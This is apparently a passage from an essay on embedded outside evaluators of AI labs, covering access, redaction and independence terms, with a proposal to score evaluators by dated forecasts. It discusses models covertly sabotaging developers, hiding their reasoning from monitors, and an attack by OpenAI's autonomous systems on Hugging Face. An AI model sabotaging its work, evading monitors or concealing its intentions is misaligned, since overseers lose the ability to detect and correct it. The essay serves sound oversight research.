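Gujarat's regulator could change auditors' terms of work, but AI companies still negotiate those terms with their auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies have since announced terms, which cover in detail what evaluators may see and publish, but not how anyone would find out whether the evaluators' judgements are right.

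### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, using company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic reasons that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see it on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

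Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. This is operational dependence, though much weaker than the Gujarat auditors' dependence on the plants that paid them.

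### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
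| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and their raw written reasoning |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse models' internal activity, using Goodfire's own software |

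Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's financial terms unusually clearly. Transluce and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire's main readers, by contrast, are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask all four to remove confidential information or delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Apollo may have to redact evidence, but OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI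 refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

These rights to describe the limits of an assessment are valuable because a reader who knows that Apollo asked for a set of records and didn't get them can discount the conclusion accordingly. But the six protocols that OpenAI lists cover scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, and none is about the assessors' accuracy.

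### More access, less published evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims under several sets of terms, and the strictest written terms did not lead to the most redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) went through a publication check under a nondisclosure agreement. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed within weeks.

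| Review | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Check before publication | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| AI research speed, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The November team probably had more to redact because it had seen extensive private data, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

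The missing measure of accuracy matters more when most of the key evidence is secret. Readers can't check the argument themselves, as they could if all the evidence were published, so they have to trust the reviewer. A record of the reviewer's past judgements would help them decide how much to do so. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so good judgement mattered a great deal here.

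### Whether "very low" can be scored

The 2025 review is long, careful and almost complete, so it is a good test of whether such a record is possible. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. It considered nine ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. METR gave its opinion on 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two.

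The review's overall verdict is "low" risk in the summary and "very low" risk in the body. No outcome could show either to be wrong. Auditors A and B, whose estimates differ tenfold, could both sign the same review. The verdict has no end date. It also covers actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", so even after a catastrophe, people could argue for years about whether Opus 4 had contributed enough to count.

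The review does contain evidence of METR's diligence. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the problems.

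A count of issues is a poor score because it depends on how many mistakes the company made in its draft, and because METR alone decided what counted as an issue. Some of METR's checks were also limited. It wanted to compare Anthropic's written answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

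Later reviews use the same vocabulary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rates the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 as "low", but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The second judgement is closer to being scorable, since the models either had or hadn't crossed the threshold. But "plausible" might mean 10% or 60%, and somebody other than METR and Anthropic would have to decide who was right.

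### One claim as a forecast

Anthropic's second main claim in 2025 was that on complex tasks Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. METR mostly agreed, but complained that "complex" was too vague, and suggested naming the length of task on which the model would fail to hide what it was doing. With a date, a test and a probability, the claim could have read like this (all the numbers are invented):

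> This forecast applies only if an outside team runs the following test by 30 April 2026. The team gives Claude Opus 4 a set of 100 software tasks that each take a skilled person about an hour, and instructs it to sabotage every one in secret. Anthropic's monitor may flag no more than 1% of honest work. The probability is 85% that the model will complete the sabotage without being flagged in at most 10 of the tasks.

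The limit on flagging honest work rules out a monitor that flags everything. The last sentence prevents a reviewer from getting credit for a test that never took place.

Now take two reviewers who both "mostly agree" with the original claim. When asked for a number, reviewer G says 95% and reviewer H says 70%. If the forecast comes true, G gains ln(0.95/0.70), or about 0.31 nats, on H. If it fails, H gains ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8 nats. If G's probabilities are right, G's average advantage is

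$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.70} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}.$$

A client would therefore need about 15 independent forecasts of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 between G and H, compared with about 2,100 audits for A and B.

The 16 verdicts in METR's review are far from independent, so they are weaker grounds for scoring a reviewer than their number suggests. Nine concern separate paths to catastrophe, and Anthropic's case on all nine relies on the same three general claims about the model's abilities and goals. If Opus 4 had turned out to be much better at hiding its reasoning than anyone thought, several verdicts would have been wrong together. A client would probably need forecasts from several reviews of different models before trusting the score.

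A good record on such forecasts would show that a reviewer understands what models can do and what monitors catch. It would not settle a dispute like A and B's, because whether undetected sabotage would lead to catastrophe would still be a matter of judgement, as with a nuclear precursor. But most of METR's disagreements with Anthropic in 2025 were about abilities, monitoring and the strength of particular tests, so a score would be most useful there.

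METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform, to calibrate expectations and notice surprises. This advice would also suit reviewers.

### What evaluators can learn from the inside

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model misses too much. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests often covered only the final version, shortly before release. The worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which no test of the model alone can reveal. Apollo's example is a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a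 company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose too early in development for tests of the final version to have caught it.

Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Embedding also makes evaluators easier to score, because they can read the records of thousands of lesser incidents and be right or wrong about each one, whereas an outsider who tests a finished model may see no failures at all.

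METR's first assessment at OpenAI looks for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. To measure how well METR does this, OpenAI could hide 20 transcripts of known misbehaviour among the records METR reviews and count how many it finds. If METR found 17, its hit rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. That interval is wide but still useful, and planting more transcripts would narrow it. METR and OpenAI have already stress-tested the company's monitors together and have provisionally agreed to do so again, so both are familiar with testing a detector on known cases, and the same method would work for METR as an evaluator.

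The second opportunity is Apollo's assignment, which consists of four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo could attach a probability to each. The third would need care, because a later discovery could disprove it but nothing could fully confirm it. Apollo would do better to forecast what a specified search of the logs will find by a set date.

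EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

### How much access the assessors really have

Critics of the OpenAI programme mostly complain that the assessors have too little access to the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers these interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve the company before the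 conversation becomes substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees with the critics about the facts and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He thinks it may well satisfy the company's commitments to the White House, but that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

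Narrow access would also distort an assessor's score. An assessor that sees only what the company selects will miss flaws elsewhere, so its hit rate would partly measure the company's choices. The remedy is to score assessors only on material they could have seen, and to report separately how much they could not see.

### Whether the evaluators are too close to the companies

Other critics worry that evaluators are too close to the people they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever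 authority METR has. This last point is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR takes no fee, so it would not lose income, but losing access could be just as damaging to an organisation that exists to study these models.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines financial and career ties among AI evaluators. Many evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has published an open letter setting out conditions for embedded evaluators, including that they be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman finds that members share board members, former employers and donors, and that some of those donors also invest in AI companies. For example, a METR board member was a founding advisor at Transluce. The head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used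 to work at OpenAI and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and suspects that many would if the industry were oil or tobacco. Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse any individual of bias.

METR's record is some evidence against capture. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes in response. In November, METR openly doubted that Anthropic had been right about its early-warning threshold. A captured auditor would be unlikely to publish either. But disagreeing with a company doesn't show that the evaluator was right, and an evaluator could look independent by objecting often and at random.

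Shared backgrounds would be a problem even if everyone were honest. If METR and Apollo searched the same records and missed the same incidents, their findings would overlap heavily, and they would seem to have found almost every incident. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving some of the same records to a team with a different background, such as a security firm, though that team would have less experience with frontier models.

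A company could also measure the effect of closeness directly by planting errors in a safety argument and giving the same file to reviewers with and without ties to its staff. If the reviewers with ties reported fewer errors, or described the same errors more gently, Gyges and Bak-Coleman would have a strong case. If the two groups did equally well, the ties would matter mainly for public trust. The company could also test the terms reviewers work under, since the same audit firms in Gujarat reported far more honestly under different rules.

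### What the rules require of auditors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories, including Anthropic, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. It also calls for internal teams to address the risks these outsiders find and for an independent board committee to oversee the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to do such assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The accord does leave these points open, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements.

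Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. Existing efforts are similar. Transluce will document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and the American accountants' professional body has joined an AI certification company in offering audits that include quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These measures would help a client avoid an incompetent or conflicted auditor but wouldn't help much in choosing between two qualified ones, because credentials reflect how auditors work rather than how often they are right.

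Brundage and colleagues had already proposed a body to oversee audit quality in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. Evaluators could deposit dated forecasts with such a body, including ones about secret models, and it could publish only the scores. This would get around the redactions, since a score reveals very little about how a company trains its models. With 15 independent forecasts a year from each evaluator, the body could tell G from H in about a year. It could also plant the test cases, so that neither the company nor the evaluator would know the answers in advance.

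Until such a body exists, the companies' board committees are best placed to keep these records. OpenAI's committee will receive Transluce's findings in full, including those on internal models that the public won't see. It could ask for a probability with each finding and check a year later which findings held up.
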